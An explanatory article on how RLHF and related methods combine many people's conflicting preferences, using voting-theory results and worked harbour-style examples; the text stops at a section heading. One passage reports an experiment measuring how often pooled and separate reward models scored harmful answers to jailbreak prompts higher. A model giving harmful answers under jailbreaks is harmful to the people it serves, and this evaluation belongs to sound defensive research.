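# Combining many people's preferences in one generative AI system

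## What it means to combine many people's preferences in one system

Preference aggregation in generative AI is the problem of deciding how one system should behave when many people want conflicting things from it. A generative system is a model that produces text, pictures, sound or video in response to a prompt, which is a request typed by the user. Millions of people may use the same system, and they all share one set of weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so a change that suits some of them affects everyone else. Research on the problem combines machine learning, which provides methods for adjusting a model to human judgements, with social choice theory, the mathematical study of how a group can turn its members' preferences into a collective decision. Much of social choice theory goes back to French debates about elections in the 1780s.

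### Why one system has to settle disagreements

A prompt leaves most of the output unspecified. Someone who asks a picture generator for "a harbour at dawn" has not chosen a medium, century or palette, so the generator uses its defaults for these, and every user who leaves the same choices open gets the same defaults. Users can override a default by adding, for example, "in watercolour", but only if they know what they want and how to ask for it. Varying the style at random still requires somebody to decide how often each style appears. Text generators also have defaults, such as how long and how blunt an answer is and which requests are refused.

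Developers commonly shape these defaults by asking people to judge outputs. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that where those people really disagree, training on their judgements already decides between their views. It turns many conflicting answers into a single collective preference, usually without anyone having stated how the conflict should be resolved.

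### From comparisons to a tuned generator

The best-known training method of this kind is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes it in three stages. RLHF starts with preference data, meaning records of which of two or more outputs a person preferred. That person, the rater, may be a paid worker, a volunteer or an ordinary user. In the simplest version, the rater sees one prompt with two outputs and picks the better one. Other versions ask for a ranking or a numerical score. Developers often split a ranking into pairs, so one ranking of four outputs yields six comparisons.

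Next, developers fit a reward model, usually a neural network, which gives each output a score. The customary link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, the assumption that the chance of preferring one output to another depends only on the difference of their scores. For a prompt $x$ and outputs $y$ and $y'$ with scores $r(x,y)$ and $r(x,y')$,

$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))}}.$$

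Equal scores mean an even chance. A gap of 0.2 means that about 55% of choices go to the higher-scored output, and a gap of 3 means about 95%. To fit the scores, developers adjust the network until the sum of

$$\log\left(1 + e^{-(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))}\right)$$

over all records is as small as possible, where $y^+$ is the output that the rater chose and $y^-$ the one that the rater passed over. A record adds little to the sum when the chosen output already has the much higher score, and a lot when the order is wrong. Each record consists of a prompt, a winner and a loser. It has no place for who the rater was.

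In the last stage developers tune the generator so that it earns high scores without moving too far from where it started:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}).$$

Here $\pi$ is the tuned generator's distribution over outputs, $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the distribution before tuning, and KL is a standard measure of the distance between them. $\beta$ sets how strongly tuning favors high-scoring outputs. In the ideal case, each output's new probability is proportional to its old probability times $e^{\beta r(x,y)}$. Suppose two styles start out equally likely and their scores differ by 0.2, the gap that matches a 55% preference. The tuned generator produces them in the ratio 55 to 45 with $\beta = 1$, and about 88 to 12 with $\beta = 10$. This is why Halpern and colleagues warn that small errors in the scores can become large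 ones in the outputs.

Direct preference optimisation, one of many variants, skips the separate reward model and tunes the generator directly on the comparison records. This literature deals mainly with language models, but neither the comparison nor the score requires text, so the output can also be a picture.

### One prompt, three styles

Suppose a generator can produce a photograph, a watercolour or a neon picture for the harbour prompt, and its users fall into two groups.

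| Share of users | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | photograph | watercolour | neon |
| 45% | watercolour | neon | photograph |

Photograph beats both watercolour and neon 55 to 45 in head-to-head votes. Watercolour beats neon 100 to 0, since both groups rank it higher. Photograph is therefore the Condorcet winner, a term named after the Marquis de Condorcet for an option that beats every rival head-to-head.

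The Borda count ranks options by the probability that a randomly chosen user prefers each one to a randomly chosen alternative. Photograph scores (0.55 + 0.55)/2 = 0.55, watercolour (0.45 + 1)/2 = 0.725, and neon (0.45 + 0)/2 = 0.225. Watercolour wins, even though 55% of users prefer the photograph to it.

Watercolour wins the Borda count because nobody puts it last, while 45% put photograph last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda winner as a compromise to which no group strongly objects, but they also report the classic complaint that broad but lukewarm acceptance can put bland outputs ahead of distinctive ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* traces the dispute over the two counts to Borda and Condorcet themselves and treats it as still open. The rankings cannot settle it because they don't record how strongly people feel. Watercolour seems the better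 default if the 55% hardly mind which of the two they get and the 45% detest photographs, but photograph seems better if the 55% care a great deal and the 45% barely do.

The example is also hard to fit with the Bradley–Terry model. Everyone prefers watercolour to neon, so their scores must be very far apart. Photograph, which scores slightly above watercolour, should then beat neon almost unanimously too, but it gets 55%. No set of scores fits all three results, so the fitting procedure returns the best available compromise. Under idealised conditions (unlimited comparisons and scores free to take any value), that compromise ranks the styles by their Borda scores, with watercolour first.

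### When majorities run in a circle

In this population the majority votes at least add up to a ranking: photograph, then watercolour, then neon. That is not guaranteed. Let three equal groups hold these rankings instead:

- photograph, watercolour, neon
- watercolour, neon, photograph
- neon, photograph, watercolour

Two thirds of the users now prefer photograph to watercolour, two thirds prefer watercolour to neon, and two thirds prefer neon to photograph. This is a Condorcet cycle. Whichever style becomes the default, there is another that two thirds of the users prefer. A reward model cannot represent the cycle because it gives each style a single numerical score, and numbers can always be ranked, with ties where they are equal. Given equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the best Bradley–Terry fit assigns all three styles the same score, so it predicts an even split on every pair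 when users actually divide two to one.

The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that the trouble goes well beyond majority voting. He asked which aggregation rules, meaning procedures that turn many people's preferences into one collective choice or ranking, could meet a short list of demands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives the list in its now standard form:

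- Unrestricted domain: the rule yields a result for every possible combination of individual rankings, including rankings with ties.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does the same.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no single person whose strict preferences always prevail, whatever the others want.
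- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if each person ranks two options against each other in the same way in two situations, the collective order of those two options is also the same in both.

Arrow's theorem is that no rule meets all five conditions when a finite group of at least two people ranks more than two options. Majority voting fails on social ordering, as the cycle shows. The Borda count fails on independence. Suppose the 45% in the original example change their minds about neon and now rank watercolour, photograph, neon. Nobody has changed their view of photograph against watercolour, but photograph's Borda score rises to 0.775 while watercolour's stays at 0.725, so the winner changes.

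Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved a companion result about rules that take a ranking from each voter and return exactly one winner. Suppose there are at least three options, the rule accepts every combination of strict rankings, and each option wins under at least one combination. If no voter can ever get a result she prefers by submitting a false ranking, the rule is a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter's favourite always wins. *Strategic Manipulation in Voting* (Endriss, 2024) proves the theorem by showing that a rule proof against false rankings must also satisfy a monotonicity condition already known to lead to dictatorship.

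The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a small example of such manipulation. Three voters rank four candidates, with four points for first place down to one for last. One voter ranks them A, B, C, D and the other two rank them B, A, C, D, so B wins by 11 points to 10. If the first voter falsely moves B to the bottom, B drops to 9 and A wins. Collecting clicks or star ratings instead of rankings does not, in general, prevent manipulation. Gibbard's original result, as Electowiki's *Gibbard's theorem* explains, is that any deterministic procedure for collective decisions has a dictator, allows only two outcomes, or is open to strategic behaviour.

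### What the theorems leave open

Both theorems are about guarantees that must hold for every possible combination of preferences, so neither implies that a given population is impossible to serve. The 55–45 example contains no cycle. One workable rule selects the photograph and another selects the watercolour, and somebody has to resolve that disagreement by argument.

Preferences are single-peaked when the options lie along a line and each person likes them less the further they are from their favourite. The 55–45 users have single-peaked preferences, with watercolour between photograph and neon. The economist Duncan Black proved that with single-peaked preferences and an odd number of voters, majority voting always produces a ranking, with the median voter's favourite first. Real tastes in pictures or prose probably don't lie along one line, though tastes in a single attribute such as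 length or brightness plausibly do.

It also helps to collect richer information than rankings, which are all that Arrow's framework allows. If people grade each option on a scale they all understand the same way, ordering the options by median grade satisfies reformulated versions of all five conditions, at least for an odd number of people. If strengths of preference are comparable between people, one can add them up, but comparability is a strong assumption, and Arrow rejected it. Medians can also reduce the incentive to exaggerate. Conitzer and colleagues imagine an evaluator who thinks a response deserves a 3 while two others give it a 6. By reporting 0, she lowers the average from 5 to 4, closer to her own view, but the median stays at 6 whatever she reports. She gains nothing by lying if she only wants a median closer to her own rating.

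Choosing at random is another way around the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which covers only rules that return one definite winner. If the system draws one user at random and produces that user's favourite, nobody has a reason to misreport their preferences, and the harbour comes out as a photograph 55% of the time and as a watercolour 45% of the time. Generators already sample their outputs, so a lottery over styles is less strange here than in a parliamentary election. More refined methods include maximal lotteries, which no other lottery beats on average in majority comparisons.

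The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that there will sometimes be an opportunity for a rater to gain by answering dishonestly, but not that raters actually do so. A rater who knows little about other raters' answers may be unable to use that opportunity, although Conitzer and colleagues caution that designers often cannot count on raters knowing so little.

### Whose preferences, about what, by which rule

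People arguing about "aligning a system with human preferences" often treat three separate choices as one. A standard RLHF project makes all three at once when it hires some raters, shows them pairs of outputs and minimises the Bradley–Terry sum.

Whose preferences count depends partly on who is recruited. Conitzer and colleagues note that projects had drawn their raters from labour platforms such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork. They suggest alternatives, such as representative samples modelled on citizens' assemblies, or representatives whom the affected people elect. Recruitment can matter more than the voting rule. If 45% of a hired pool favoured photographs and 55% favoured watercolours, the reverse of the user population, watercolour would win both the majority votes and the Borda count, even though most users would prefer a photograph.

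People can also compare outputs, endorse written principles that another person or a model uses to judge outputs, or choose between whole models. One person's answers may conflict across these levels. A user who prefers the photograph of the harbour might sincerely accept the principle that an unspecified style should be one that few people dislike, which in the example leads to watercolour. People can't usefully rank models by inspecting their weights, so they have to vote on how the models behave.

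Even after everyone has agreed on the voters and the options, someone still has to choose a voting rule. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 ballots and three options in which three well-known rules (the Borda count, instant runoff and ranked pairs) each produce a different winner. A technical step can also change the rule without developers noticing. Halpern and colleagues observe that developers often reduce the raters' split on each pair to a single majority label before fitting the reward model. This replaces the Borda count with Copeland's rule, which ranks options by how many head-to-head majorities they win. In the 55–45 example, this data-cleaning step would change the top-ranked style from watercolour to photograph.

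There are five broad views on how to serve such a population. Some people think developers should pool everyone's comparisons in a single reward model and tune the generator to it, because this method works at scale and tends towards compromise. Critics accept the goal of one shared system but object that nobody chose the rule it uses to combine preferences, so they want developers to pick a voting rule openly and defend its properties. A third group prefers crowd steering, in which many people select, vote on or branch from outputs, and their choices direct what the system generates next. A fourth wants people to agree on general written principles first, then judge individual outputs by them. A fifth rejects the need for a single answer and would give photographs to the 55% and watercolours to the 45%.

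## The case for one preference model trained on everyone's ratings

The pooled approach treats every comparison, whoever made it, as evidence about a single scale of quality. The other proposals are based on objections to this practice, some of which are good and need an answer.

### Error, shared taste and thin data

Raters misread prompts, get tired and press the wrong button. If such errors were the only reason their answers conflicted, averaging would be the obvious fix. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) makes this idea precise. It studies hidden context, meaning anything that affects a rater's answer but isn't given to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, mood or reading of the instructions. A rater's valuation of an output can be treated as the output's average value over all such contexts plus a deviation. If the deviations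 are independent from output to output and follow the same distribution for each, then under a mild further condition, a model trained on enough comparisons will rank the outputs by average value without knowing who answered or why.

The assumption suits accidental clicks, which are about as likely on one picture as on another. It fits the harbour example badly because opinions of the photograph vary much more than opinions of the watercolour. The photograph is ranked first by 55% of users and last by 45%, while no one ranks the watercolour lower than second.

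A second argument is that people share many preferences. Hardly anyone wants a picture of a sailor with seven fingers or an answer to a question they didn't ask. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that pooled methods have worked well on tasks where raters mostly agree.

Pooling also suits the data developers can get. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, expect real projects to collect only a few comparisons from each person, and a separate model fitted to a dozen answers would mostly fit noise. Results surveyed by Halpern and colleagues weaken this argument by showing that, under some structural assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to recover the mix of preference types in a population. But this requires knowing which two answers came from the same person, and the standard record includes only the prompt, the preferred response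 and the rejected one.

The best argument for pooling may be that comparisons contain less information than critics of pooling want to extract from them. Suppose half of all users value output B three points above output A, and the other half value it one point below. B is better on average. If the gaps are instead one point above and three points below, A is better on average, but every comparison comes out the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues use a similar example to prove that no deterministic algorithm can always recover average values from anonymous comparisons, however many it has. Critics who object that pooling ignores strength of feeling therefore need to collect different data. Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that, among rules that award fixed points for each place in a person's ranking, only the Borda count can be calculated from the share of people who prefer each option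 in each pair.

### The record in text

Early evidence for pooling ratings at scale came from OpenAI. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, tuned GPT-3 on rankings from about 40 contractors. Raters preferred answers from a tuned 1.3-billion-parameter model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter model. When the models were the same size, they chose the tuned model's answers about 85% of the time. The contractors agreed with one another on roughly 73% of comparisons. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, still describe RLHF as a dominant method for fitting models to human preferences.

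Direct preference optimisation reaches the same target by a shorter route. In the ideal case, RLHF multiplies each output's old probability by $e^{\beta r(x,y)}$ and rescales. Turning that around gives the score in terms of the probabilities:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)} + c(x).$$

The term $c(x)$ is the same for every output to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry model subtracts one score from another. Developers can put the remaining expression into the Bradley–Terry loss and adjust the generator directly. The method still pools all the comparisons, and it handles disagreement the same way the Bradley–Terry loss does.

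### The record in pictures

Image researchers adopted the same approach in 2023. The best-known public reward models for images are ImageReward, PickScore and the Human Preference Score (HPS) series, and their datasets have grown quickly.

| Scorer | Year | Preference data |
|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 2023 | about 137,000 comparisons by trained annotators |
| HPS | 2023 | choices among 98,807 pictures for 25,205 prompts, from a Discord community |
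| PickScore | 2023 | over 500,000 comparisons by users of a web app |
| HPS v2 | 2023 | 798,090 choices on 433,760 pairs of pictures |
| HPS v3 | 2025 | about 1.17 million comparisons |

*Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) introduces PickScore and tests it on choices held out from its training data. PickScore predicted about 70% of them correctly, compared with 68% for human judges and 61% for CLIP, a general model that measures how well a picture matches a caption. This supports the claim about shared taste, since a single model with no information about the individual user predicted that user's choices slightly better than other people did, though it still got about three in ten wrong.

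Developers then tune generators using these scorers or directly on the comparisons. Wallace, Dang and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Model Alignment Using Direct Preference Optimization*, used about 850,000 comparisons from the PickScore project to tune Stable Diffusion XL, which turns random noise into a picture over many small steps. The probability of a finished picture is hard to compute for such a model, so they instead compared how well the tuned and original models removed noise from the chosen and rejected pictures. Evaluators preferred the tuned model's pictures about 70% of the time on a standard set of prompts. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, returned to reinforcement learning. Their generator makes a batch of pictures for each prompt, and training raises the probability of those that PickScore rates above the batch average.

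A 70% win rate over an untuned model is good evidence that people like the tuned model better than the old one, but little evidence about whether they would prefer it to a model tuned by a different rule. Suppose the untuned generator produces the three harbour styles equally often. A generator that makes only watercolours wins 45% of comparisons against photographs, half against other watercolours and all of them against neon, or 65% overall. One that makes only photographs wins just 53% overall, even though most users prefer photographs to watercolours. This can happen because a win rate against a fixed baseline is a Borda score, with the baseline supplying the alternatives.

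### Why the fit ranks outputs by Borda count

The link between Bradley–Terry fitting and the Borda count takes only a few lines to prove. Suppose each output to a prompt can have any score at all, and the data cover every pair equally. Write $p(y,z)$ for the share of people who prefer $y$ to $z$, and $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ for the Bradley–Terry curve. The pair $y,z$ adds this to the loss:

$$-p(y,z)\log\sigma(r(y)-r(z)) - (1-p(y,z))\log\sigma(r(z)-r(y)).$$

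Raising $r(y)$ slightly changes this amount at the rate $\sigma(r(y)-r(z)) - p(y,z)$, the predicted share minus the actual one. At the minimum these rates must sum to zero for each output, so

$$\sum_{z\neq y}\sigma(r(y)-r(z)) = \sum_{z\neq y}p(y,z).$$

The fit may get individual pairs wrong, but it must get each output's total wins right. The right-hand side is the Borda score of $y$ multiplied by the number of its rivals. Adding $\sigma(r(y)-r(y))=1/2$ to both sides turns the left-hand side into $f(r(y))$, where $f(t)=\sum_z\sigma(t-r(z))$ runs over all the outputs, including $y$. This function is the same for every output and always rises with $t$, so one output has a higher fitted score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

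The mathematics is much older than language models. Halpern and colleagues trace the central equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on calculating tournament results. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as did Ford in 1957. These authors assumed that the data came from a Bradley–Terry model, in which case there is no conflict to resolve. Anderson and colleagues stated the result in nearly its present form in 2009, and Siththaranjan and colleagues applied it to RLHF, where the conflict between raters is the interesting part.

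For the harbour example, with neon set to 0, the equations give about 1.52 for watercolour and 0.99 for photograph.

| Comparison | Users | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| photograph over watercolour | 55% | 37% |
| photograph over neon | 55% | 73% |
| watercolour over neon | 100% | 82% |

Every prediction is off by 18 percentage points. The fitted model has to match each style's total wins, so an error on one pair forces an equal and opposite error on another. The model also wrongly predicts that a majority prefers watercolours to photographs. If a generator started with the styles equally likely, tuning it with $\beta = 1$ would make it produce about 55% watercolours, 33% photographs and 12% neon pictures. Stronger tuning would increase the share of watercolours further.

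Real reward models compute each output's score from a list of numerical features, so they cannot set every score freely, and this can break even basic guarantees of the Borda count. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, divide the resulting error into two parts. One comes from outputs that the features fail to tell apart, and the other from preference shares that no single scale can reproduce. Richer features reduce the first but tend to increase the second, because they expose more comparisons that conflict. In tests on jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate number of features, so using a larger reward model does not by itself resolve disagreement.

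### What changes when developers take a majority vote first

The same proof shows why Copeland's rule replaces the Borda count when developers first reduce each pair to one majority label. Every $p(y,z)$ is then 1 or 0, so an output's total wins equal the number of rivals it beats by majority, and a majority of 55 to 45 counts as much as a unanimous vote. Photograph beats two rivals and watercolour beats one.

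An and colleagues point out that when all the labels on a pair agree, the loss has no finite minimum, because a wider gap between the scores always fits a little better. A penalty on large scores is therefore needed to keep them from growing indefinitely. Siththaranjan and colleagues include such a penalty in the proof of their theorem, so the ranking still holds.

The distinction helps explain two apparent contradictions in the literature. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) likens reward models to Copeland winners, which conflicts with the Borda theorem unless the labels are already all-or-nothing. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) asks why RLHF works so well when it violates almost all the basic conditions of voting theory. According to Dong and colleagues' summary, part of the answer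 is that RLHF respects majorities and Condorcet winners if a single rater labels each pair.

That is less reassuring than it sounds, because when a pair has only one label, the majority is just one person's choice. Suppose one randomly chosen user labels each pair for one harbour prompt. Watercolour comes top 45% of the time and photograph 30%, and in the remaining cases the three labels form a cycle. Over thousands of similar prompts, the single labels again add up to the population's shares, so a reward model that learns a general score for each style returns to the Borda order.

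Small panels hardly change this. With three raters per pair, the majority label favours photograph over watercolour about 57% of the time instead of 55%. It would have to favour photograph more than two thirds of the time for photograph to overtake watercolour in the pooled fit, which in this example takes panels of at least 19 raters. Panel size is therefore effectively part of the voting rule, since it decides the winner here.

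### When a minority has more at stake

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger of pooling with an imaginary admissions assistant for American high-school students. Its developers ask customers whether they like to see information about Pell Grants, an aid programme for low-income students. Most customers are well off and would rather read something else, so tuning makes the assistant provide less of this information. The majority gains a little, but poorer students may lose the means to pay for college. The Borda count doesn't prevent this, because with only two options it is the same as a majority vote and there is no compromise option for it to favour.

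They also experimented with a public set of chatbot comparisons in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They trained one reward model on each kind of label and a third on the pooled labels, then tested all three on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. The helpfulness model scored the harmful answer higher on 52% of jailbreaks, the harmlessness model on 4% and the pooled model on 25%. On ordinary prompts, the pooled model scored the more helpful answer higher 68% of the time, close to the helpfulness model's 73%.

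The experiment was designed to make pooling difficult. In the original data, the prompt usually revealed which standard applied, and the pooled model learned to switch between them. The experimenters therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel half the comparisons by the opposite standard, so that the prompt no longer helped. The result applies to disagreements the model cannot detect, and it often cannot detect differences between anonymous raters.

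Their remedy keeps a single pooled model but outputs a range of scores for each answer, which is wide where raters disagree. Judging answers by the bottom of the range cut the jailbreak figure to 13% in the better version, with helpfulness at 66%. HPS v3 does something similar for pictures, learning a spread as well as an average score. Developers can therefore pool the data without discarding the signs of disagreement.

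### Compromise or blandness

A defender of pooling can accept the Borda theorem and say that a shared default ought to be a compromise, as watercolour is. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of result as counterintuitive. In its example, three people out of five like blue best and put red second, while the other two like red best and put blue last. Red wins the Borda count by seven points to six, even though a majority prefers blue. Red still seems a sensible choice for the colour of a shared room, because nobody ranks it last.

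The Borda count also limits the influence of people with extreme views. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that an output's Borda score is the average, over people, of its percentile in each person's own ranking. Someone who detests photographs can rank them last, but the strength of her dislike has no further effect. For this reason the count fails the students who need grants, but it also prevents a small group with strong feelings from taking over the default. Siththaranjan and colleagues also consider it potentially dangerous to cater to the most extreme preferences.

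The objection that the results are bland is harder to dismiss. Watercolour is at least the favourite of 45% of users, but a style that is nobody's favourite can also win. If we add a generic digital illustration that everyone ranks second, and keep the order of the other three styles the same, illustration wins with a Borda score of 0.67, ahead of watercolour at 0.63 and photograph at 0.55. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) implies, in its account of the Borda count, that the loss function can similarly make a chatbot feel like "the safe average", even without explicit safety tuning.

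Whether illustration is a bad default depends on how far second place is behind first, which the comparisons don't record. In the original example, watercolour wins only because the candidates include neon, which is nobody's favourite. Without neon, the pooled fit would put photograph first, 55 to 45. A developer who defends watercolour as the fair compromise therefore also has to explain why neon belonged in the comparison.

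A single preference model is easiest to defend when users can notice a default they dislike and ask for something else. For example, a user who dislikes the style of a generated image of a harbour can add "photograph" to the prompt, but a student whose assistant never mentions Pell Grants may not know to ask about them.

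## The case for choosing the voting rule openly

Developers who pool everyone's comparisons apply something close to the Borda count or Copeland's rule, and they can do so without knowing it. Conitzer and colleagues object to this. They describe training on comparisons from people who disagree as an opaque or flawed form of aggregation, and they want developers to choose the rule deliberately, with help from social choice theory.

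The argument also applies beyond RLHF. Any procedure that turns conflicting judgements into one set of defaults uses some voting rule, whether or not the developer knows which one. Changing the loss function, the features or the way pairs are drawn can change that rule.

### Adding an explicit vote to training

The simplest proposal from Conitzer and colleagues adds one step to RLHF. Developers ask a jury, rather than a single rater, to rank the outputs for a prompt. A named function combines the jurors' rankings into one collective ranking, and the reward model learns from that. The choice of function still determines whether the system favours a watercolour or a photograph, but the choice is now documented, so people can object to it. However, collecting 20 rankings per prompt takes 20 times the work of collecting one.

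One variant uses predicted votes. Developers train a model on raters' characteristics as well as their judgements, so that it can estimate how a given kind of person would score a given output. They run it for a large sample of simulated people who match the population, then combine the predicted scores by a stated formula. Another version skips fine-tuning. The system generates many candidates for each prompt, the simulated electorate votes on them, and the user receives the winner. Both variants need fewer real judgements, but they depend on how well the model predicts the tastes of people who supplied little data, and a carefully chosen formula doesn't help much if those predictions are wrong.

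All this effort is only worthwhile if the usual method has real faults. Critics have proved several.

### Overruling a unanimous preference

If scores can take any value, the pooled fit can't rank neon above watercolour, because everyone prefers watercolour and the Borda count respects unanimity. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* proves that this guarantee can fail when the reward model has to compute scores from features. Under the Bradley–Terry loss and a broad class of other convex losses, the fitted model can score an output higher than one that everyone prefers to it. The proof assumes that each output has a fixed list of numerical features, and that the model's score and each rater's taste are both weighted sums of those features. Every rater ranks every output, so the failure isn't due to a lack of data.

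Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, retrace the original counterexample, which is easy to restate in terms of pictures. Suppose the model has only two features, brightness and sharpness. A larger group judges pictures by the sum of the two. A smaller group likes dark pictures and doesn't care about sharpness. Three pictures have these features:

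| Picture | Brightness | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

The larger group ranks A first, B second and C third, and the smaller group ranks them in reverse. The groups therefore split in the same proportion on every pair, so the loss is smallest when B's score is exactly halfway between A's and C's. Scores proportional to brightness alone meet this condition, so the fitted weight on sharpness is zero.

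Now suppose each picture has a near-copy, so similar to the original that adding the copies barely changes the fit. The copy of C is very slightly darker than C and sharper by twice that amount. The larger group prefers the copy because its sum is higher, and the smaller group prefers it because it is darker. The model's scores depend almost entirely on brightness, so it ranks the copy below C.

One set of weights has to serve every comparison, and pairs that differ a lot influence those weights more than pairs that differ a little. Using a more flexible model does not guarantee unanimity. Hollender and Kraiczy show that it can still fail when the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree or comes from a small neural network with one hidden layer. They also find a remedy that keeps the usual loss and changes the data. For weighted-sum scores, unanimity holds if the compared pairs differ equally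 often in every direction and always by the same amount. Real comparisons don't meet this condition, though developers could select or reweight them to come closer.

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* instead changes the rule to a variant of Copeland's rule that considers only rankings a weighted sum can produce. This rule never overrules a unanimous preference, and it matches the majority on every pair whenever a weighted sum can do so. The paper also proves that no weighted-sum rule that uses only the majority result on each pair can guarantee that it will follow unanimous preferences, so taking majority labels first is not enough.

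How much this matters in practice is debatable, because thousands of raters hardly ever agree unanimously, as Hollender and Kraiczy concede. They think unanimity matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Still, a model that can get a unanimous comparison wrong can presumably get a 90% majority wrong for the same reason, and majorities of that size are common.

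### Copies on the ballot

Conitzer and colleagues use a dinner vote to illustrate another fault. A group prefers a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one by 52% to 48%. Then someone lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options. Its supporters split 26% to 26%, and the Indian restaurant wins under a rule that counts only first choices.

The Borda count is sensitive to copies too, in a less obvious way. Suppose raters compare nine nearly identical photographs of the harbour, one watercolour and one neon picture, and they divide evenly between any two of the photographs. The Borda scores are:

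- each photograph: (8 × 0.5 + 0.55 + 0.55)/10 = 0.51
- watercolour: (9 × 0.45 + 1)/10 = 0.505

Photograph now wins, although with a single photograph on the ballot watercolour led by 0.725 to 0.55. Nobody's taste has changed.

With nine near-identical watercolours, the photograph would also win, by 0.55 to 0.545. The result depends on the neon picture's share of the ballot. Watercolour outscores photograph only because it beats neon unanimously, and that is enough only if neon makes up more than a tenth of the candidates, but here it is one of eleven.

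The candidates usually come from a generator, and Halpern and colleagues point out that generated outputs tend to cluster around a few types, with many minor variations on each. What the generator tends to produce therefore influences which style wins, whatever people think of the styles.

Procaccia and colleagues (2025), whose work Halpern and colleagues survey, propose to fix this by weighting the candidates. They place all possible outputs in a space where similar outputs lie close together. A candidate's weight $w(y)$ is the probability that a random point in this space is closer to $y$ than to any other candidate. A comparison between $y$ and $y'$ then counts $w(y)\,w(y')$ times in the loss:

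$$-\sum_{y\neq y'} w(y)\,w(y')\,p(y,y')\log\sigma(r(y)-r(y')) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_y w(y)\,r(y)^2.$$

The final term is the usual penalty on large scores. If the three styles each occupy a third of the space, each of the nine photographs has a weight of 1/27. Together they count as much as the single photograph did, and watercolour leads again. Procaccia and colleagues prove that if people's preferences change smoothly across the space, adding a near-copy barely changes any score.

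The repair still requires a judgement call. By the same arithmetic as before, watercolour wins only if neon pictures occupy more than a tenth of the space, and their share depends on which features and distance measure the developer selected. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee holds only relative to a fixed geometry. A developer can at least publish and defend the distance measure, which is hard to do for whatever mix of pictures the generator happened to produce.

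### What the same rankings can hide

The harbour population shows how much can depend on the strength of feeling that comparisons leave out. Let each user value their favourite style at 1 and their least favourite at 0. Photograph is then worth 0.55 on average. The average for watercolour depends on how the 55% feel about their second choice:

- If they value it at 0.9, watercolour is worth 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.9 = 0.945.
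- If they value it at 0.1, watercolour is worth 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.1 = 0.505.

Each person ranks the two styles the same way in both cases, but watercolour is far better in one and photograph is slightly better in the other. The styles are equally good when the majority values watercolour at about 0.18.

Since no rule can always find the best output, theorists measure how badly a rule can do. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable total welfare to the welfare a rule achieves with limited information. Suppose 55% of users prefer photographs, 45% like only watercolours, and each person's favourite style is worth 1 to them. Always producing watercolours does worst if the majority gets almost nothing from them, when the ratio is 0.55/0.45, or 1.22. Always producing photographs does worst if the majority likes watercolours almost as much, when the ratio is 1/0.55, or 1.82. Producing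 71% watercolours and 29% photographs lowers the worst case to 1.15.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) more realistically assumes that people answer inconsistently. Each person has their own values $u$, between 0 and 1, and chooses $y$ over $y'$ with probability $\sigma(\eta(u(y)-u(y')))$, where $\eta$ measures how decisively people choose. This inconsistency helps because people who barely care answer almost at random, while people who care a lot nearly always pick the same side. With $\eta = 5$, photograph gets 35% of the answers against watercolour when the 55% who prefer photograph value watercolour at 0.9, and 55% when they value watercolour at 0.1. The head-to-head vote now favours the better style in both cases.

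The help has limits. The probability curve flattens out as the gap in values grows, so a very strong preference shows up only a little more clearly than a fairly strong one. Gölz and colleagues exploit this in a worst-case population. A small minority values one special output at 1 and all others at nothing. Everyone else gets nothing from the special output and a tiny amount from each of the others. By choosing the right group sizes, they make every comparison split 50–50, so the data look the same whichever output is the special one. When there are many outputs, no rule based on one comparison per person can then guarantee a distortion below

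$$\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}.$$

### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

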